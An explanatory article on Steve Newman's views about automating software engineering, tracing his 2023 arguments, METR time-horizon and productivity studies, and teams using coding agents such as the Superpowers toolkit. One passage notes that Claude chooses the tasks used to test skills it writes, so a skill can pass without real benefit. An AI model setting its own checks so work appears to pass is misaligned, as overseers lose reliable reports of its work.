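# Steve Newman on how far AI can automate software engineering

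## Newman's career and his 2023 case that coding is not engineering

Steve Newman is a software engineer, startup founder and writer on artificial intelligence. He has worked as a programmer since 1985 and has co-founded eight software startups, according to his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute. The best known is Writely, a word processor that ran in a web browser. His three-person company built the first version in 100 days in 2005. Google bought the company and turned Writely into Google Docs. Newman stayed at Google until 2010 and led the effort to unify file management across its applications. He then founded Scalyr, a data company that the security firm SentinelOne bought in 2021.

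He left that job early in 2023, shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-4, and says he became absorbed in AI the day of the announcement. GPT-4 was a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Newman began writing about LLMs on a blog called "Am I Stronger Yet?", reusing the title of his older blog on software engineering. He later renamed the newer blog Second Thoughts. He is now chairman and president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit that tries to make disputes about AI intelligible to policymakers and the public. He knows firsthand how people build and maintain software, but he has never worked in an AI laboratory and has said that he reasons about how laboratories train their models from the outside.

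Most of Newman's argument depends on the kind of programming involved. His experience is with production systems, which real users depend on and a team must keep running, fix and extend for years. Researchers usually compare AI models on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of clearly specified programming tasks that a script can score. Today's coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, read files, write code, run it and correct themselves over many steps. In 2023 such agents were experimental, and most programmers who used AI typed questions into a chat window or accepted suggestions from an autocomplete tool. Newman asked how much AI's good results on small, well-defined tasks revealed about the job he had done for decades.

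### What a senior engineer does

His first long answer, *I'm a Senior Software Engineer* (2023), drew on cases from his own career. One came from Writely, which let several people edit a document at once, so the browser had to send each person's changes to the server every few seconds. The standard algorithms for finding the difference between two texts were too slow for the browsers of 2005. Newman wrote a simpler one that scanned forward from the start of the document to the first difference, scanned backward from the end to the last one, and uploaded the text in between. Even that was too slow, because it took one step per character and a document could hold tens of thousands of characters. After a few days of despair, he solved the problem by comparing blocks of about 500 characters at a time and using a binary search to find the exact spot, which cut 10,000 steps to about 20.

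He then gave GPT-4 the same problem twice, once with generous hints and once with few. In the session with generous hints, it identified all three ingredients (both ends, blocks, binary search) but never combined them. Every program it wrote was wrong, too slow, or both. Newman was more bothered that it had no evident plan and dropped good ideas as readily as bad ones. On the related problem of merging two people's edits, for which published solutions exist, GPT-4 gave excellent advice and recommended a code library that Google engineers had originally written for Google Docs.

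One reader objected in the comments that some of the failures on the blog happened simply because LLMs process text in chunks of several characters, which makes tasks about individual letters difficult. That is a fair point about some of Newman's examples, but it applies less here because GPT-4 only had to write a program that compares characters, not compare them itself.

Newman could not even pose his other cases to a chatbot. When Writely moved onto Google's infrastructure, he sat through a meeting that presented 14 data storage systems, then spent weeks reading design documents and talking to people whose information was often out of date or biased towards their own product. Later, a new search index used about six times the computing power his team had projected. The team had calculated that the average document was accessible to only 1.1 people. It took months to find that a few hundred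 files, out of hundreds of millions, caused the excess. Each of these files contained thousands of words and was shared by thousands of people and edited thousands of times, which produced billions of index entries.

These stories come from one engineer, who picked memorable ones, so they show that the job includes such work but not how much of an ordinary week it takes up. Late in 2023 Newman, who posts on the forum LessWrong as snewman, made the general claim that coding as GPT-4 did it was "nowhere near the top of the hierarchy of skills" in serious software engineering. He compared inferring from it that AI would soon do the whole job to watching a robot chisel well and expecting it to sculpt.

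Newman's best evidence was his own experience. In high school he won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and had by then been programming for almost ten years. Yet he would have been little use to an engineering team, because he had no idea how to plan a project, organise a codebase, design code that others could maintain, plan a debugging session, weigh trade-offs or read between the lines of a poorly written requirements document. Almost two and a half years after his first medal, he still struggled to debug a fairly simple piece of college coursework. His experience shows that a person can excel at short, well-posed problems years before becoming a competent engineer. An AI might develop these abilities in a different order, but his experience still undercuts any forecast of engineering skill based on contest results.

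### The two missing mechanisms

In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), Newman tried to explain why AI seemed to be mastering one human skill after another. He observed that the tasks it had mastered had two things in common. They needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace, so a new hire could do them in the first five minutes on the job. And a qualified person could plausibly finish each one in minutes without going back to revise. A tennis player who wins all four major tournaments has done something impressive, he wrote, but nobody expects the player to master cycling next. At that point he thought human-level AI was decades away.

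*Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* (2023), his LessWrong post on how to measure progress, applied the same reasoning to tests. People use chess as a stand-in for reasoning, or the bar exam for practising law, because such tests are self-contained and easy to score. Those properties also let a machine pass using methods that do not work for the real activity. Newman wanted milestones taken from real work with economic stakes.

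Newman traced the gap to two missing mechanisms. One was exploratory work, his term for reaching a result through plans, drafts, dead ends and revisions instead of in one pass. *Process vs. Product*, his 2023 post on the subject, starts with how developers train an LLM. They show it trillions of words and adjust it each time it fails to predict the next one. Nearly all of those words come from finished products, so the training text includes working code but not the debugging behind it, and the Sherlock Holmes stories but not Conan Doyle's plotting. Someone writing a textbook may realize mid-paragraph that an idea belongs two chapters earlier and go back to change the outline, but the printed book doesn't show this.

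The other was long-term memory. In *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* (2023), where AGI means AI as generally capable as a person, Newman went through the places where an LLM can keep information:

- The model's weights, the connection strengths set in training, hold general knowledge but do not change afterwards, so they cannot absorb anything about a particular project.
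- The token buffer, the running transcript that the model reads, only accumulates. The model cannot edit or delete what is in it.
- A vector database, which retrieves stored passages that resemble the current topic, can lengthen the model's reach. But if it merely files away the chat history, then a note to do some task and a later note that the task is done both stay there for good, and the to-do list becomes useless.
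- Plugins, meaning outside software that the model can call, could maintain a proper list, but only if someone trains the model to manage its own records across every kind of work.

Newman concluded that designers would have to build long-term memory into the network and its training, as they had done with attention, the mechanism an LLM uses to pick out the relevant parts of its transcript. He acknowledged that he had no practical experience with vector databases.

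Newman thought more scale would not fix either problem. He knew of no argument that extra neurons and extra text would give an LLM a long-term memory. Exploratory work lacked training data, since nobody had a trillion recorded steps of people debugging programs or writing novels. He also thought it would not help much to instruct a model to split a job into steps and do them one by one, because the steps of a hard job become clear only during the work.

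He saw two possible solutions. AI developers could record people at work, though a recording would miss the time an engineer spends thinking silently. Or they could let a model practise by trial and error, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had done by playing Go against itself. A game of Go has a clear winner, but it was unclear who would score a million practice programs for legibility and security. A practice run might yield only one training signal, at the end, whereas ordinary LLM training yields one per word. *Process vs. Product* also lists ways its forecast could fail. One that stands out in hindsight is that LLMs might become strong enough to talk themselves through a complex job step by step, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples.

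### The exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo

In late 2023 Newman made this argument to people who expected much faster progress. Three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, had debated on LessWrong when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2027. Commenting as snewman, Newman called that level of automation highly unlikely within four years and proposed a test case, a software project that takes a reasonably skilled engineer one week. He argued that an AI fit for 99% of remote jobs would have to manage such a project and could not do so in a single pass or without memory. He saw no reason to believe the available workarounds would be good enough.

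Kokotajlo attributed AI's modest economic effect to "schlep", the tedious work of turning a capable model into a usable product. Newman replied that if that were the whole explanation, some laboratory should already have shown an LLM completing one substantial software project under favourable conditions, and he knew of no such demonstration.

Kokotajlo answered that he saw from inside OpenAI how much of AI research is coding, and that many of the parts GPT-4 could not yet do looked achievable in a few years. Newman found this hard to believe but conceded that Kokotajlo had inside data that he lacked. Kokotajlo agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on memory and exploratory work. But he thought this progress had already begun, and that the workarounds Newman regarded as hacky might be enough after some years of tinkering. If four years passed without such progress, he would admit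 he had been "totally wrong about something".

The crux was whether memory and exploration required a new design or could be achieved with patches and targeted training. Kokotajlo suggested that models lost track of long tasks because nobody had trained them on long tasks. Newman accepted the diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion about timing. He argued that the rapid gains so far had relied on a huge stock of text, that no comparable stock existed for days or weeks of connected thought, and that the new techniques needed to make up for it would take time to find, refine and turn into products. He invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. He would not confidently rule out success by 2030, but he doubted that a version usable in the field would exist by 2027.

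After Kokotajlo proposed a bet, Newman offered a measurable prediction. A coding assistant would pass if it could complete, without help, 80% of real-world tasks that would take time X for a reasonably skilled engineer who already knows the subject and the codebase. A much lower percentage would let an erratic system pass, and a much higher one would probably demand superhuman ability. He left X open, so he had defined a test but not yet made a forecast. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, the blog version of his milestones post, he imagined X ranging from one hour to one month, and foresaw that timing people on month-long tasks would take a month of someone's work per data point.

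### Practice environments for long tasks

Erdil, one of the three original debaters, gave the most direct reply to the training-data argument. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) agreed that the obstacle was a lack of data. They wrote that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would also have failed, however much computing power was used. But they argued that laboratories can create the data needed for long tasks. Laboratories can first train a model on recordings of professionals at work, so that it sometimes succeeds, and then use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) in simulated workplaces that contain the tools, colleagues and complications of a real job.

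The three wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which supplies such environments, so they had a commercial interest in concluding that environments are the bottleneck. They nonetheless agreed with Newman about the hard part of software engineering. A script can check whether new code passes tests, but it is much harder to grade whether the code is maintainable, whether the AI understood a customer who had no full specification in mind, or whether it avoided a decision that will constrain the team later. They therefore expected software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs that AI partly automates and among the last that it fully automates.

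### The week-long project in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since built something close to Newman's sliding scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and sets AI agents to the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the probability p that an agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t:

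p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a reflects the agent's general ability and b how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which occurs when log t = a/b. The 80% horizon occurs when log t = (a − 1.39)/b and is always shorter. A two-hour horizon describes the length of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and the agent does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

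Horizons have grown faster than even close observers expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that in January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR was running out of long tasks, and in May it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The practical difficulty Newman had predicted also arose. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

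On November 20, 2026, METR published results from an enlarged suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A week-long task is the test case Newman proposed three years earlier, with a deadline that is still a year away.

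ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of one 40-hour week could therefore be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. The later growth in horizons, which is the part that bears on Newman's case, was therefore harder to achieve than the early leap from 3 minutes to 30.

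METR's week is also easier than the week in Newman's proposed bet. He asked for 80% success, and METR's headline figure is for 50%. He measured task length by how long an engineer who already knows the codebase would take, whereas METR times people who are new to the task and so take longer. He also specified real-world tasks, while METR's original suite consists mainly of self-contained problems that a program can score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this last difference. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, horizons looked two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If the ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon shrinks to 13 to 20 hours, before any adjustment for the 80%. By Newman's standard, X has probably not reached a week.

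The same article from Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also contains the strongest evidence against him. Its author had AI agents work almost unaided on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One product matched or nearly matched a sizeable commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features in others. The article also cites a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. This is the demonstration Newman had asked for in 2023. For work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, Redwood put the March 2026 horizon at between a month and several years at 50% reliability, and far lower at 90%.

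The explanation applies to exploratory work. The agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, repairs what fails and repeats, so a bad decision delays the project but rarely ruins it. Easy checking also helps during training, since a laboratory can reward success automatically. Newman had named trial-and-error practice as a possible solution but doubted it, and repeated self-correction resembles the workarounds that Kokotajlo had defended. Kokotajlo was therefore closer to right about exploratory work wherever tests can reveal the agent's mistakes. The case is less clear for memory. In *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (2025), Newman noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just named continuous learning as what AI still lacked for AGI. Yet agents have reached week-long tasks, which suggests that such projects require less continuous learning than Newman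 supposed.

His hierarchy of skills holds up better on tasks that have no test. Redwood's author found the agents' code quality low and their taste and judgment poor, and thought these were improving substantially more slowly than general ability. METR's November update also included tasks without a test. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an account in MIT Technology Review.

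Newman's claim about 99% of remote jobs covers the period to late 2027 and remains unsettled. He offered the week-long project as something an AI would have to do before it could replace those workers, so even an AI that fully met his criteria for the project would not settle the claim.

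## What engineers reported and what studies measured, 2025 to 2026

Newman's 2023 argument that coding is a small part of engineering drew mostly on his own career. In spring 2025 he and his colleague Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman gathered a wider range of experience by interviewing more than 25 engineers, managers and other tech workers about how AI was changing their jobs. The conclusions are hers. She published them on his blog as a guest post, *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*

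### What the interviews found

Stinebrickner-Kauffman, in *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, reported that AI had not yet transformed most tech jobs. Large gains came mainly on small, well-defined greenfield projects (new software with no existing code to work around) or when an engineer was learning a new programming language. On other work, reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code could use up all the time saved in writing it. AI also did little to reduce the time spent on specifications, testing or meetings, so the gain over a whole job was much smaller than the gain on coding. The people who reported the biggest gains were not engineers by title but knew enough about code to ask for a small program and judge the result. One was a former engineer who had moved to other roles about a decade earlier and now routinely built websites for his projects.

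Many interviewees said their companies had practically stopped hiring junior engineers and data analysts. Stinebrickner-Kauffman attributed part of this to the general slump in tech hiring. A coding bootcamp had told her that demand for engineers was just as weak in industries that banned AI tools, such as finance. But she thought AI was probably also a major factor. One manager at a company of about 200 people did not think AI was making his team more productive, but his executives expected AI to do entry-level work within a year, and he thought this had changed whom they wanted to hire. None of the interviewees could tell her where experienced engineers would come from if nobody trained beginners.

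She also rejected a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By her account, he had said that AI could be writing 90% of all code before the end of 2025. She cited Newman's objections about memory and planning, and added that even tech companies could not change their habits so quickly. Amodei had actually given an earlier date in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), recorded on March 10. He expected AI to reach 90% in three to six months, with programmers still deciding what to build and how to design it.

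Stinebrickner-Kauffman was right about 2025. That October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code at Anthropic, and 90% on only a minority of teams. At Google, AI's share of new code was 50% that autumn and 75% by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). DX, which surveys developers at more than 500 organisations, found a lower average of 22% in the last quarter of 2025 and 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev. By June, DX had published *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*.

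John Gruber was less critical of Amodei in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He thought AI might well be writing 90% of new lines by March 2026, but noted that people were using it to create software that nobody would otherwise have written. This makes the share of lines written by AI a poor guide to productivity. Redwood guessed that even at 90%, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

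### Three theories of engineers' jobs

Stinebrickner-Kauffman heard three theories about where engineering jobs would go:

- **Cheaper software raises demand.** Economists call this the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total spending rises. Companies would commission software that was never worth the cost before, and would need more engineers to design, guide and maintain it.
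- **AI is one more layer of abstraction.** One experienced engineer pointed out that programmers once wrote machine code by hand. Compilers, automatic memory management and software frameworks each automated skilled work, and each time the profession adapted.
- **Full automation.** AI takes over most engineering work, and engineers are among the first to lose their jobs.

She leaned towards a version of the third, in which engineering jobs decline steeply even if AI does not cause mass unemployment.

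In April 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, Newman said that the number of engineers needed per line of code was falling fast while the number of lines was rising fast, and that he did not know which change would have the larger effect. He thought it plausible, "maybe even probable", that the number of jobs would not fall, at least until AI became better than people at all non-physical work. He thought the jobs might change as much as transport jobs did when cars replaced horses, perhaps becoming something like product management. People running software companies had told him that one person with a set of agents now did what a team used to do. He guessed that employers would therefore want people who communicate well and can work without established practice to guide them.

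The disagreement is largely about demand. If one engineer can do the work of four, the number of engineers will rise only if employers want more than four times as much software. Neither the interviews nor the podcast could settle whether demand will grow that much, and both relied on people's accounts of their own work, which METR had by then shown could be unreliable.

### METR's randomised trial

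In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025.

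Since the developers defined and forecast each task before the coin flip, they could not tailor the work to the tool. METR measured the change in completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

METR estimated S = 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the AI tasks were by chance slightly harder, and METR's regression corrected for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

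Newman called the result a 19% decrease in productivity, which slightly overstates it. A developer who takes 1.19 hours to do an hour's work completes 1/1.19 = 0.84 of that work per hour, a drop of about 16%. Likewise, a developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% was estimating a 25% rise in output per hour (1/0.8 = 1.25).

Newman is one of four people thanked in the study for "close review, feedback, and support throughout the project", and METR gave him early access to the results. He was not one of the study's authors.

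### Newman's reading of the trial

Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, considered how the result could be spurious and concluded that it was real. The effect did not fade as the novelty wore off, as it should have if the developers had been working harder without AI to beat the machine. The developers used AI in 84% of the screen recordings for AI-allowed tasks, and ignoring the tool could explain only a lack of gain. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, divided evenly between the two conditions, which is evidence against their having abandoned tedious tasks when they had to do them by hand.

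Newman was less sure about overuse. Developers said they had used AI as much as possible on 57 tasks and were experimenting with it on 119. He thought overuse might have contributed to the slowdown, since those who used AI as they normally would were slowed less. Becker and colleagues described the slowdown as similar in both groups and listed overuse among the factors with an unclear effect.

Newman attributed the slowdown mainly to the quality of the AI's code, which usually fell short of what these projects demanded. Developers would write a prompt, wait, review the code, reject it and try again, and many eventually wrote the code themselves. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. They spent more time prompting, waiting and reviewing than they saved on writing code and looking things up.

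The setting was also difficult for AI. Much of what a developer needs to know about an old codebase is not written down. One developer in the trial compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, information the model could not have had. The developers also had an advantage over the AI in knowing their projects' strict style rules by heart. People with five years' experience of a project work quickly, so the AI had to beat a high standard. This fits Newman's 2023 distinction between succeeding on coding benchmarks and doing production engineering.

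Newman still believed at least some of the reports of huge gains, because many concerned small new projects, where AI did well. He thought the developers in the trial might have used some of the extra time to do more thorough work, or might have worked longer but with less effort. He expected the tools to improve, and noted that none of the developers had adopted coding agents such as Claude Code, which were too new. But he thought the trial might mean that AI would start speeding up its own development later than some forecasters believed.

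Newman most wanted readers to remember that the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had actually slowed them down. METR (2025) also considered "people are bad at estimating speedup" a more robust takeaway than the slowdown itself.

### METR's follow-up

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out zero effect.

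METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the developers who expected most from AI increasingly refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long a single task took. METR decided to redesign the study. METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that more recent models cause "material acceleration".

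The slowdown therefore no longer applies to current tools, probably not even for the developers who experienced it. Newman had expected this, but the change came within months, which weakens any inference from the trial about the longer-term pace of AI. His warning about self-reports still applies, including to METR's own conclusion. METR's case for a larger gain rests partly on what developers told it, and the first trial had shown that developers can be wrong about how AI affects their speed.

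### More code, and a queue for review

Records of finished work avoid that problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, and the company approached its target in the tenth month. By then AI wrote about 90% of pull requests.

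AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate was a gain of 46%. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and could have come from AI (through better models or automated reviewers, for example) or from something else. AI therefore multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, close to Redwood's guess that 90% AI-written code would less than double productivity. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending. By April 2026 it was paying $856 per developer per month for Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July.

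This is strong evidence against treating the 2025 slowdown as typical of AI at work, but it supports Newman's explanation of the slowdown. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

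Newman had wondered whether AI was producing bloated code whose problems would compound. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that developers later reverted (undid). The typical pull request also grew larger, which suggests that people were not merely splitting their work to meet the target. Reverts reflect only failures that someone notices soon, not whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years, so Newman's question remains open.

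The clearest downside was in code review, where a second engineer checks a change before it goes in. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped by handing much of the work to AI. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, and the gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output or employment. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had predicted that faster coding would create a bottleneck in testing, and the same reasoning applies to review, a neighbouring stage.

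In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only 30%.

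Their explanation is that each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage, X, and human effort, H. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25. Anything below 1 means that the inputs mostly complement each other. In the standard form of such a model, the output of a stage is

Y = (a·X^−3 + (1 − a)·H^−3)^(−1/3)

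where a is the weight on X, and the exponent −3 equals (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and AI supplies unlimited code while people do no more than before. The first term then vanishes, and output rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%.

That matches what Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interviewees described, and it supports Newman's view that coding is one part of a larger job. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. This is some evidence against the theory that cheaper software creates its own demand, which matters for the future of engineers' jobs. But the study did not cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where much of the new demand could be.

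In April 2026, Newman still trusted AI with some kinds of engineering work more than others. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled replacing the data engine beneath SentinelOne's main product after SentinelOne bought his company. He would not have let AI write that engine with little supervision, though he wondered whether this would change in a year or two. But he would gladly have had agents investigate a hundred questions about the old system, such as how much data it held and which queries customers ran. His team had struggled to answer these by hand, and a wrong answer would not have taken the product down.

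## Coding agents and Newman's own tools, November 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, a few months after writing about the slowdown in METR's trial, Newman began hearing from programmers who reported the opposite. They said they got more done each week than the week before and saw no limit ahead, though he had only their accounts as evidence.

### Teams that automate their own work

In *Hyperproductivity*, Newman (2025) identified four traits that these teams shared. They used AI aggressively and built their own tools to fit the way they worked. They spent their time improving how the work got done instead of doing it, and they used their tools to improve those same tools. He defined a hyperproductive person as someone who delegates the job to AI and works on making the AI do it better. By this definition, even deciding what the AI should do is a failure to delegate fully.

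The loop resembles recursive self-improvement, but a person drives it and the AI model stays the same. Instructions, scripts and procedures accumulate around the model.

Newman's most detailed example was Jesse Vincent, an entrepreneur who wrote a toolkit called Superpowers for Claude Code. It directs the agent through each project in order:

1. Ask questions until the task is clear.
2. Sketch a design and present it in short instalments, with a pause for comments after each.
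3. Write a detailed plan for building the design.
4. Check the plan against the task and the design.
5. Carry out the plan a few steps at a time, comparing the work with the design along the way.

The agent writes tests before it writes any code, then revises the code until the tests pass. Vincent's other rules are in a separate 1,600-word file. The agent must stop and ask for help when stuck, find the root cause of a bug instead of hiding the symptom, and record failed approaches in a journal. Vincent was supplying by hand much of what Newman had found missing from LLMs in 2023. The planning and checking guide the agent through exploratory work, and the journal is a simple form of long-term memory.

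One of the first skills (reusable written procedures for the agent) in Superpowers explains how to create skills. When Vincent wanted Claude to manage several lines of work in parallel, he described the procedure, and Claude wrote the new skill and added references to it in the existing skills that needed them. Claude also tests a new skill much as it tests code. It invents a task that the skill should help with, confirms that an agent fails the task without the skill, and then checks whether an agent succeeds with it. The first check identifies instructions that the model doesn't need. But Claude chooses the task, so a skill can pass without making Vincent faster on his real projects.

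Newman's other cases were less detailed. Liu Xiaopai, a Chinese programmer who works mostly alone, had one or two dozen products earning money and reported a profit of more than $1 million a year. Liu said programming was a small part of his business and that he now spent more time automating the rest. To name a product, he has Claude generate 10,000 possible web addresses overnight and check which are available.

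At Microsoft, Sam Schillace, who co-founded Google Docs with Newman, managed the team behind Amplifier, a system that turns a description of a way of working into a reusable tool. Many of the tools the team builds with Amplifier improve Amplifier itself. Paul Payne, an engineer on the team, wrote that Amplifier had convinced him that programmers' timeline was "months, not years".

### Newman's doubts

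Newman had recently repeated his view that AI lacked important cognitive abilities and that full automation of software engineering was years away. The new reports left his confidence "shaken, but not yet broken".

His first reservation was that every project he knew of was small and new, while most engineers work on large, mature codebases. The largest and oldest project the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier itself. He also expected agents to fail at complex, novel work. They pursue unimportant details, persist with an approach that cannot work, or misunderstand their situation in ways that ruin all their later work. An agent that reviews its own work may catch obvious errors but miss a failure of judgment, or it may raise needless objections and create more work for itself.

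Redwood's experiments in early 2026 suggest that size was less of an obstacle than he thought, at least where tests could expose mistakes.

Two of his other doubts would apply even if every report were accurate. Teams choose tasks that suit their tools, so their gains are weak evidence of what AI would do for other tasks. The teams might also be exceptional with or without AI. Instagram, for example, had only 13 people when Facebook agreed to pay a billion dollars for it. To learn how much AI contributed, someone would have to compare the same people's work with and without it, as METR did, and nobody had done so for these teams.

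Newman also thought people tend to overestimate how quickly a new technology will spread, though with AI he suspected they might overestimate the next six months and underestimate the next two years. The style of work could slow adoption. People who worked this way called it exhausting, because they had to supervise several agents at once and automate any routine they settled into. Some teams spent thousands of dollars a day on AI. He did not expect writing 100 times as much software to make anyone 100 times as productive.

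### The signs he said to watch for

Newman listed developments that would show hyperproductivity becoming more than a niche, starting with a dramatic increase in the number of hyperproductive teams. Coding agents did spread. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, says they became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, the month of Newman's post. An independent engineer writing on LessWrong in *how i handle automated programming* stopped writing code that September and stopped reviewing it in November, after repeatedly asking "Why am I the limiting factor here?" Van Eyck (2026) reports in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* that agents were by then opening more pull requests than people were at the most advanced companies, while the median company's AI seat cost $12. These reports describe heavy use of agents but don't include the number of teams whose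 tools improve one another, so the number of hyperproductive teams in Newman's sense remains unknown.

He also expected teams to adopt ready-made toolkits instead of building their own, which did happen. By April 2026 Newman himself was using Superpowers, which he described on the Cognitive Revolution podcast as a very popular plugin. It was the only set of skills he had installed.

The evidence is mixed on whether the approach works beyond small greenfield projects. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports on a retreat of senior technologists that the consultancy held in Switzerland in June. It names modernising old systems as the clearest near-term use of AI and describes working methods for COBOL programs on mainframes. It also treats building self-improving feedback loops around agents as part of an emerging discipline. But Thoughtworks sells modernisation work,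 and participants complained most consistently that agents produced code much faster than any team could verify it. The weak result that He and colleagues found for older repositories is another reason for caution.

There is little evidence from outside software engineering beyond cases like Liu's. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution, uses agents to help produce the podcast. He told Newman he had hoped to become more efficient but ended up doing more, such as making a custom song for every episode, in the same time or slightly longer.

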